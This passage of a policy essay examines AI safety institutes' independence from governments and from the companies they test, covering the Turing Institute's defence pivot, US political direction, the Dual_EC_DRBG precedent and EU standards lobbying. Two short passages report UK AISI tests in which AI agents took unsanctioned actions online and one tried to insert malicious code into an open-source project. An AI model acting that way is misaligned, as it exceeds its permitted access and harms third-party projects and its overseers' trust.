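Informal agreement is faster but lacks the votes, replies to comments and regular reviews that ISO and IEC require. The Network's guidance sets out no voting rule, public consultation or way to appeal. Outsiders had some indirect influence because the US centre invited comments on its own draft, but the American government decided which comments to accept.

Members of an informal group may also have unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the second joint exercise as "extractive collaboration". Singapore led the exercise, built the tools and ran the tests, while Kenya scored the Kiswahili replies and wrote their analysis. The paper found no record that Kenya had chosen the models, defined the measures or had a right to repeat the evaluation. "Extractive" seems too harsh for the Network as a whole, since Kenya wrote ten fraud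 tasks and their tools for the third exercise. But Kenya had no formal vote in either exercise, so it could not help vote down a method it disagreed with.

ISO's formal procedure is only partly open. Its ballots are mostly private, and a country with few experts has little chance to influence a draft before the vote. The Network's guidance is free to read, and evaluators are not required to follow it.

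That last defence weakens if regulators start to rely on the guidance. The EU AI Office, which can penalise companies under the AI Act, helped run the third exercise's cyber security tests. If its staff came to see the Network's methods as the normal way to test a model, companies might have to follow a text that no standards body had voted on. One solution would be to send the settled parts through formal procedure while the institutes keep working on the rest. NIST's planned zero draft on testing could do this for practices such as keeping logs and separating the questions used for tuning from those used for the final score.

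Formal procedure would help less with disagreements over what counts as harm. In the third exercise, annotators disagreed about whether an agent could safely send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. More test runs cannot settle that question, and the Oxford interviewees doubted that standards bodies handle questions of this kind well. A legislature or a data protection authority would have a better claim to decide it than the Network or an ISO committee.

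## Independence from governments

Evaluators in other countries who adopt a British or American testing method rely on the institute that wrote it, which is risky if a government can tell the institute what to find. An institute is independent of its government to the extent that ministers and officials cannot decide what it studies, concludes or publishes.

A body can be independent in some of these respects but not in others. The state pays judges and usually appoints them, for example, but it cannot tell them how to decide a case.

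### Five lines of independence

- Legal status: whether the institute exists separately from the government in law. If it does not, ministers can usually rename, merge or close it by their own decision.
- Money: how much of the institute's income comes from the government, and on what conditions.
- Mandate: who decides what the institute works on.
- Appointments: who chooses the institute's head and who can remove that person.
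- Freedom to publish: whether the institute can release findings without a minister's permission, including findings that embarrass the government.

| | Alan Turing Institute | UK AISI | The US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | High: a charity with its own trustees | Low: part of a government department | Low: part of a federal agency |
| Money | Low: mostly government grants | Low: the department's budget | Low: the federal budget |
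| Mandate | Partial: trustees decide, but the main funder sets conditions | Low: ministers decide | Low: the administration decides |
| Appointments | Partial: the board appoints, but a minister pressed for new leaders | Low: a government adviser became director | Low: the administration controls the leadership |
| Freedom to publish | Fairly high: a charity for research and education | Partial: publishes its own failures, but has no legal guarantee | Partial: publishes tests and guidance, but in the president's vocabulary |

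These scores are judgements, and the last row is the least certain because a report that a government suppresses usually leaves no public trace.

Ministers changed UK AISI's mandate when they renamed it in February 2025, announcing that it would concentrate on serious security risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In August 2026 it gained a new director, Henry de Zoete. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a long-term government adviser who helped to establish the institute.

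The institute has still published findings that reflect badly on itself. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the institute's own team identified and disclosed the incident. The team also admitted that it had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. The disclosure shows that a division of a government department can publish bad news about its own work, but not whether it could pass the harder test of publishing a finding that undermined a minister's policy.

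### The minister's letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The Turing Institute has much stronger legal protection. Its charitable object, according to Open Charities' *The Alan Turing Institute*, is to advance public education in the data sciences, mainly through research, sharing knowledge and engaging the public. Under English charity law, a charity cannot exist to carry out a government's directions. If a minister asks the institute to change course, its trustees must decide for themselves whether the change serves its charitable object.

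However, refusing would be expensive. Most of the institute's £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), provided the main grant of £100 million over five years, or about £20 million a year.

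In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities". BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that Kyle suggested overhauling the leadership. Further government investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter, and Kyle said the long-term funding arrangement could be reviewed the following year. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quoted him as writing that work outside defence "would need to be reoriented". Kyle also wanted closer relationships with the intelligence services, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025).

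In August, staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They wrote that the letter had caused "a crisis in governance" and that losing the £100 million grant could make the institute collapse. But they also accused their own leaders of misusing public funds and overseeing a "toxic internal culture", according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. The commission opened a compliance case.

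The institute agreed to most of what Kyle wanted. On 15 August it promised to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Gurr told staff in a letter that defence should not be the "sole focus" and that some work on health and the environment would continue. He also announced in the letter that government officials and institute staff had already formed a senior working group, according to BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. On 4 September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation, saying the reorganisation was concluding and it was the right time for new leadership.

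Two parliamentary answers later that month show how the government viewed the institute's independence. On 18 September, Vallance (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, told the House of Lords that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute "to deliver on [the secretary of state's] vision". On 19 September, Vallance (2025), in a second answer, also titled *Alan Turing Institute*, replied to a 3 September question about the possible closure of the institute's Public Policy Programme. He said that the institute was "an independent organisation" and was handling its consultations on such changes internally. Both statements can be true, since the minister can set the direction through the grant and let the trustees decide which jobs to cut.

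The trustees did not give way completely. The new science programme that the institute announced in October 2025 covered defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health, according to *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Horton, 2025). The institute was already working in all three areas.

By then Kyle had left the science post in a cabinet reshuffle, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. But the pressure continued in spring 2026, when a review for UKRI found that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a "single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* says the institute was to produce a plan by September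 2026, which would then be independently assessed. The institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, came from HMGCC, the government's centre for national security engineering.

In November 2026 Times Higher Education reported the more favourable review finding, that the institute was making "positive progress" on value for money. This is reassuring about the institute's survival but is weak evidence about its independence, because an institute that did exactly what its funder wanted might well score highly on value for money.

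Kyle's letter was one of several causes of the upheaval. In late 2024, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership, and by April 2025 the institute planned to continue only 22 of its 104 projects. A writer for UnHerd (2025) argued that the institute had been slow to recognise the importance of large language models and had become too absorbed in political debates about ethics. Many projects would probably have ended even without Kyle's letter. The priority for defence is much easier to trace to the government, because it appeared in his letter and then in the funder's recommendations, and the grant gave the trustees a strong reason to accept it.

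Defence work may also limit what the institute can publish, even if nobody censors it. Researchers who use classified data cannot release all their results, so a larger share of the institute's work could be unavailable to foreign governments and standards committees.

### What happened to the team behind the treaty work

The new priorities leave little room for the kind of research that led to the institute's work on HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method. The Alan Turing Institute's *Impact* page lists the Council of Europe among the subjects of its Public Policy Programme's work. Helen Margetts founded the programme in 2018 and directed it until 2025. She and her co-director, Cosmina Dorobantu, left the institute in July 2025, the same month as Kyle's letter.

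Both now lead the London School of Economics' Data Science Institute, which is to become a "Global Institute for Technology and Society" (LSE, 2026). Two more members of the programme, Florian Ostmann and Chris Thomas, followed them in March 2026 (LSE, 2026). Ostmann had led the Turing Institute's work on the AI Standards Hub, a project to share knowledge about AI standards and encourage international cooperation on them. Thomas had advised British regulators. The Turing Institute therefore lost senior people in standards as well as public policy.

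The writing of HUDERIA depended heavily on David Leslie, who held posts at both the Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London. A speaker's biography, *David Leslie*, credits him with leading the writing as a specialist adviser to the treaty committee from 2022. Queen Mary describes HUDERIA as joint work by researchers at the two institutions.

The Council of Europe had adopted the method eight months before Kyle's letter, and work on the accompanying resources continued afterwards. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy* page lists the Turing Institute as the Council's partner in preparing the practice cases for training. There is no public evidence that the government objected to the treaty work or tried to change its content.

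The larger effect may be on the next treaty or method. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reported that the institute would close, complete or spin out a "significant" number of projects. AI governance is not one of the three areas in the institute's 2025 programme. If the Council of Europe wanted a similar framework in 2027, the people best able to write it might be at universities. They could still advise the Council, but they would need other funding, and the British government would no longer get credit for their work.

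### Political direction of the US centre

In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the US centre's name and revised its mission. Wählisch notes that the new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

The centre's mandate gives it two conflicting jobs. It is supposed to measure what AI systems can do, but also to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. Suppose its scientists found that a test in a draft European standard was accurate but expensive for American companies. As evaluators, they should report that the test works, but as representatives of American interests, they would have a reason to stress its cost. A European expert who heard them criticise the test could not easily tell which job they were doing.

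The mandate also directs the centre to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in the systems of US adversaries. NIST highlights its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the centre's home page. Such an assessment may be accurate, and a government has good reasons to want it. But the mandate gives the centre more reason to publish faults in Chinese models than in American ones, so the balance of its publications is not a reliable measure of which country's models are safer.

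#### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

The clearest case of political direction is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction affects a whole category of the framework as well as passing remarks, because the third governance category recommends that organisations prioritise "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when managing AI risks.

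NIST could carry out this instruction without finding any scientific fault in the text. The original wording may also have had political origins, since NIST published it under an administration that promoted diversity policies across the government. But the public could follow its development through workshops and two drafts, whereas in 2025 the White House announced in advance which subjects NIST had to remove.

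The revision is not finished, so its effect abroad is uncertain. A foreign guide that refers to the deleted category would have to be updated or keep referring to the 2023 edition. Other countries could also keep the old wording, which NIST cannot remove from their documents.

#### "Super intelligence" in technical guidance

President Trump's order of September 2026 replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official usage, and it has already affected the US centre's name and NIST's technical publications. The centre's draft guidance is called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and NIST also lists a document on responding to incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". In October, the State Department extended the term to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, except in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department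 orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

The change of name makes American guidance harder to use internationally, although it does not make any test less accurate. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, so scientists free to choose their own terms would be unlikely to have chosen it for ordinary models. A foreign reader could mistake a guide to testing those models for a guide to something that may not exist. NIST's experts would also have to change the wording back before offering such a text to the AI committee of ISO and IEC, which still use "artificial intelligence".

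#### Changes of director and the White House

The centre has also had unstable leadership. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, according to the Taiwanese report *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (TechNews, 2026).

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by the news website The Information, which cited unnamed officials. By that account, in about April 2026, around the time of Fall's appointment, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report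 to Kratsios and Cairncross.

A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might make the centre more effective, since its advice would reach AI policymakers sooner. It would also leave fewer layers between the president's staff and the scientists who test models. The report relies on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor the department had commented when Reuters published it.

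### Dual_EC_DRBG

A government has previously advanced its own interests in an international standard under the guise of technical advice, in the case of Dual_EC_DRBG. This method for generating random numbers came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

Encryption depends on random numbers. A computer uses them to make secret keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. Since truly random numbers are slow to collect, a computer normally starts with a small secret value and uses a formula to stretch it into a long sequence.

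Dual_EC_DRBG's formula uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number s means adding it to itself s times. This is easy to do, but it is practically impossible to work backwards from the result to find s. At each step the generator does two things with its secret value s:

1. it calculates sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate as random bits;
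2. it calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret value.

The standard supplied P and Q but did not explain how anyone had chosen Q. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number e such that P = eQ. That person could take the point sQ from the output and multiply it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The result gives the generator's next secret value, which an attacker can use to compute every later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, publicly demonstrated this weakness in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of planting it, and nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency knew e.

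By then Dual_EC_DRBG was already in two standards. American experts, including NIST and NSA staff, had worked on it for a US banking standard, and the American side brought that work to ISO. The international standard, ISO/IEC 18031, included the method in 2005, a year before NIST's own publication. Both drew on the same American drafting work, in which NIST's reputation helped make the NSA's contribution acceptable.

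At least one NIST cryptographer, John Kelsey, had noticed the problem, and in 2004 he asked a colleague in the drafting group where Q came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q openly, and that he had not been allowed to discuss this in public. NIST went ahead despite this exchange.

In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to the newspaper, one memo stated that the agency had eventually become the standard's "sole editor". That month NIST advised against using the method, and in 2014 it removed the method from its guidance. The US government has never confirmed that the weakness was deliberate, but the leaked memos and the secrecy about Q make an innocent explanation unlikely.

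#### The 2014 review

NIST asked its outside advisory committee to investigate, and the committee brought in a panel of experts that included the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel. Their report of July 2014 found that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's expertise. It recommended several remedies:

- NIST should hire more cryptographers of its own and work more with outside researchers.
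- It could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it.
- Its procedures should be open, with records of who contributed what and how NIST dealt with objections.
- NIST should review its legal duty to consult the NSA and seek changes if the duty prevented it from developing the best standards.

In 2016 NIST adopted a revised process for cryptographic standards, with principles such as transparency, openness and technical merit. These remedies addressed a weakness that the five lines of independence do not capture well, which is that an institute without enough expertise cannot judge advice from a more powerful part of its own government. They did not change who funded NIST or appointed its director.

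The loss of trust outlasted the flawed method. When the NSA proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, to ISO, experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2018 ISO decided against adding the ciphers to its main standard for lightweight encryption, although nobody had found a back door in either. Sound work can evidently be rejected abroad because delegates distrust the government behind it.

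The case is directly relevant to AI testing because the US centre's mandate requires it to develop evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The 2014 remedies would transfer fairly easily. For each test, the centre could name the agencies that contributed, explain its choices and publish enough for an outsider to look for flaws. Publication matters most, since Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness only because NIST had published the whole formula.

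### Whether a state-directed institute can advise neutrally

Critics of state-directed institutes can draw a general argument from these cases:

1. A government that takes part in making an international rule has an interest in what the rule requires.
2. That government controls its institute's money, mandate or leadership.
3. People whose jobs depend on a government tend to give advice that suits it.
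4. Neutral advice does not depend on whom it suits.
5. Therefore a state-directed institute cannot give neutral advice on international rules.

The first premise is true of most of the important provisions, but not all. Governments care whether a treaty covers national security, but few have a stake in whether an evaluator uses different questions to tune a prompt and to calculate the final score. That may be one reason the safety institutes could agree to recommend this.

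The second premise clearly holds for UK AISI and the US centre. It also holds for the Turing Institute's funding, although the charity is legally independent.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The Turing Institute changed its priorities under pressure, but there is no evidence that it altered a finding. UK AISI published an account of its own failure. The instruction to revise the AI RMF supports the premise more strongly because it concerned the content of a document. In the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST's staff seem to have acted more out of deference to the NSA's expertise than out of fear for their jobs.

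The fourth premise depends on whether "neutral" covers an institute's agenda as well as its findings. An institute can report accurately on the risks it studies even if a minister chooses those risks, but its agenda would then not be neutral. A standards committee that received ten sound papers on cyber attacks and none on discrimination could still write a one-sided standard.

State direction is a good reason to expect bias in an institute's choice of subjects and to check its findings, but the findings can still be accurate. Other countries can often check them, as Japan and Australia did when they repeated some of Singapore's multilingual tests on their own systems.

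Defenders of the institutes also question whether they should be judged on neutrality. They argue that states negotiate treaties and approve standards through national bodies, so a delegation without an institute's help would still defend its country's interests, but with less technical knowledge. They also argue that elected ministers have a better claim than scientists to decide which risks deserve public money. In their view, an institute resembles a lawyer who openly represents a client, and other delegations can take that allegiance into account.

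This defence works best when the institute's role is obvious. An American delegate who argues for American interests deceives nobody. The defence is weaker when a government presents its preference as a technical finding, as the NSA apparently did, because other delegations then do not know to allow for that government's interests.

Ties to the state also give an institute access that an independent charity would find hard to get. An evaluator may need classified knowledge of biological or chemical weapons to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build one. UK AISI and the US centre can consult government experts who have that knowledge. An official body may also find it easier to persuade companies to share unreleased models, although this makes it dependent on those companies.

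This access is more useful at home than in an international negotiation. A British minister can ask officials to verify a classified finding, but a Brazilian delegate has to take it on trust. Institutes can reduce this problem by publishing their method and keeping only the dangerous details secret, or by letting an allied institute repeat the test. Neither solution helps a country that isn't an ally.

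### Germany's planned institute

Germany can still decide how independent its institute will be. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, DE-AISI. The plan gained wider attention during a public debate about whether criminals or hostile states could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack the country's financial system. The institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Wählisch wrote that, as of September, the government had not yet settled many of the questions that will determine what the institute can accomplish.

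The institute's mandate is the least settled of these choices. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, wants the institute to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in areas such as employment, health care and policing. With the narrower mandate, Germany would probably send experts to the Network's discussions of dangerous capabilities but have less to contribute on topics such as a standard for programs that rank job applicants.

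Wählisch recommends giving the institute stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. These protections would not require the state to give up all control. Wählisch accepts that decisions about acceptable risk are political, but argues that scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge.

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which advises on the safety of food and chemicals, already works roughly in this way. It is publicly funded and falls under the agriculture ministry, but by law ministers cannot instruct it on its scientific assessments. The government set it up in 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis, to separate the scientists who assess a risk from the officials who decide what to do about it. A similar law would give DE-AISI a guarantee that neither UK AISI nor the US centre has.

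Such a separation can mean that nobody acts on a finding, so the government also has to decide who must. If DE-AISI discovered that a model could break into banks' computers, responsibility might fall to the European AI Office, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency or its regulator of telecommunications and other networks. Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction and when the public should learn of the danger.

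The institute's location could affect its independence a little, but its budget, its director's term and its right to publish would matter more. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it. In Berlin, staff would be near the ministries they advise. Munich offers technology companies and a research community, and Darmstadt and Saarbrücken have strong computing research. But even in Berlin, a director with a fixed term, five years' funding and a law protecting the institute's findings would be harder to control than a director in Saarbrücken with a one-year budget and no right to publish.

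## Dependence on the companies being tested

Even if the law protects a safety institute's findings from ministers, the institute still needs help from private companies to test AI systems. Those companies own the most capable systems, know most about how they behave and employ many of the people qualified to examine them. The institute therefore has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the firms it has to judge.

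If UK AISI adopted a developer's testing method, the method could pass into the Network's guidance, and from there to evaluators in other countries who have never dealt with that developer.

### Expertise capture and its signs

Expertise capture occurs when a public body depends on a regulated industry for knowledge, access or staff, and so comes to see problems as that industry does. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer provides the model before release, recommends the test its own scientists use, and sends an engineer to explain the results. After a few years, the institute's staff may assume that the company's test is the right way to measure the danger, even though nobody has lied to them and the test may be a good one.

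Expertise capture is harder to allow for than lobbying, because the advice may seem neutral even to the person giving it. A minister knows that a lobbyist argues for a client, and an official who takes a bribe knows that the company is buying a decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about regulatory capture in general, saying that it need not be corrupt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, traces the problem to policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested".

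An institute can cooperate with a company without being captured by it. It can accept the company's model and explanations but still choose its own questions and publish the answers. It is also not capture when the institute agrees with the company because of the evidence. If researchers with no ties to the company examined the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, dependence would not be needed to explain the agreement.

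An institute captured by a company might soften a finding after the company had seen a draft, which a researcher could detect by comparing the draft with the published report. It might also avoid certain questions. A researcher could look for this by comparing its agenda with those of evaluators who have no access to lose, though ministers also steer what institutes study. Or the institute might adopt the company's method without comparing it with alternatives. Using the method is not by itself evidence of capture, since it may be the best available.

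Institutes rarely publish the drafts and correspondence needed to check whether companies influenced them. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns how companies could influence an institute.

### Access that companies can refuse

UK AISI tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, according to the OECD's entry on the institute. These companies have no general legal duty to let the institute test their models before release.

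In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

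The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with the British before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer count on its privileged access.

In this case the pressure came from a government, but it worked only because the companies were free to refuse the British. Even when access is normal, UK AISI may get to see models later than the US government. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary preview of certain models by the US government before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

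The fear of losing access has already affected British policy. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced AI models if it passed a law regulating them. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials feared that creating a new regulator would end UK AISI's early access to American tools.

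This is good evidence of dependence, but not quite of expertise capture, in which a minister would no longer see the need to insist on testing. Reynolds argued that Britain was in too weak a position to insist on it, not that the models were safe or that testing them was pointless.

There is some evidence on whether regulation drives models away. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith uses these figures to warn against regulation, but they can also support the view that regulation drives few models away. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and the UK has none, yet the gap between them is only four percentage points, and most models reached both markets without delay. However,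 the figures cover public releases, and a company that wants British customers could still refuse to show British testers a model early.

### Research agreements, consortia and recruitment

Some of the institutes' relationships with companies go beyond testing. The AI Security Institute has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. Such an agreement can let public researchers see parts of a company's systems that outsiders otherwise couldn't. It can also steer them towards questions that interest the company. The size of that risk depends on who chooses the topics and whether the company can delay publication.

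Companies also advise institutes collectively. In February 2024, NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support the US centre. Its members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities and civil society groups. As members, the companies could regularly recommend their own methods, though this is not evidence that NIST adopted any of them uncritically.

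Some official work includes documents written by companies. NIST hosts Microsoft's comparison of the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001, although the comparison contains errors. The ETSI committee on AI security, by contrast, made its references to company documents optional in the final standard.

Recruitment is probably the tie to AI companies that institutes would find hardest to give up. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a research director. Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US centre in 2024. People also move in the other direction, as Elizabeth Kelly did when she joined Anthropic after directing the US centre.

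These moves are poor evidence of capture. Former laboratory staff may bring their old employer's assumptions, and officials who hope for a job at a laboratory may hesitate to embarrass it. But someone who gives up a company salary to test models for the government may be unusually worried about what the companies are doing. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to know whether evaluators with company backgrounds judged models more leniently than their colleagues did.

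### Company seats on the EU standards committee

Companies have a more formal role in technical standards, because their employees help write them. JTC 21, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act. Neither association publishes a list of the people involved.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the list for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whose participation was clear from other members' posts or from conference biographies. It found 143 people.

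| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The 55% figure includes both companies and consultancies, whose clients are usually unknown. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, with four each from Microsoft and IBM.

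Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every claim of membership in its count, and the European Commission told it that more than 200 experts took part. If exactly 200 took part, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on whom the search missed. The group sees no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants have an obvious commercial reason to do so. Still, the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, which it considered normal for highly technical work.

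National delegations cast the formal votes, so a company with offices in several countries can join several national committees. One anonymous expert told the group about hearing delegates from seven countries voice very similar opinions and then realising they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, though a head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed.

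Company staff can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A committee could therefore adopt a company's method without comparing it with any other.

Companies did not always win. According to an expert on the committee, large technology firms pushed to make ISO/IEC 42001 the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the European editor for the topic. Other experts objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and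 some interviewees suspected the delay suited the companies, which preferred to settle standards at the global level.

The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed out that transparency is part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. The same code commits participants not to reveal the identity or affiliation of anyone else at a meeting. After a further complaint from CEO, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent and accountable.

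### The 2024 interview study of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is the most detailed study of how AI companies might capture American policy. It relies on expert opinion from 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

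They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. This is broader than expertise capture because it includes lobbying and political donations. But it is stricter in one respect, because a body that had adopted the industry's outlook would not count as captured until a harmful policy resulted.

The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

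| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer officials towards certain problems and remedies | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby through meetings, events and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies affect research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
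| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which influences officials | 7 |

Agenda-setting, information management and status are the channels closest to expertise capture. One interviewee said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than officials. Another thought the many company comments on NIST's AI RMF might have been a mild case of information overload, in which officials receive more material than they can assess.

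The numbers show in how many interviews participants treated a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The interviewer showed participants a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. Interviewees also gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy has gone against the public interest.

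A former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to support "the most extreme" forms of regulation. The experts in those offices may have brought the industry's outlook with them, or they may have noticed that some of the proposals would not work. An interview is not enough to determine which of these happened.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, searches news articles for signs of industry influence. It uses 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. But the articles covered large international AI events, and journalists are more likely to write about a lobbying row than about an official who ignored a company's advice.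 Like the interviews, the articles help identify possible capture to investigate, but they are a poor measure of how much there is.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticisms

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies data and AI, has been a persistent critic of the safety institutes' dependence on the companies they test. In 2024 it argued that the institutes' tests would have limited value while companies decided what the testers could see. It also argued that testing a model in isolation reveals little about the safety of products built with it.

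In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that much AI governance still relied on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure by the organisations that develop or use the systems, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the group's latest assessment, from July 2026, which says that UK AISI has built world-class technical capacity but still relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when testers identify harm.

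This complaint is mainly about weakness rather than bias, but the two are connected. When UK AISI finds a dangerous flaw, it can only ask the developer to fix it, and a developer is more likely to listen to an institute it gets on with.

### Findings that developers did not want

UK AISI's publications are the best evidence against the charge that it has been captured by the companies it tests. In its July 2026 tests, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute named the models responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

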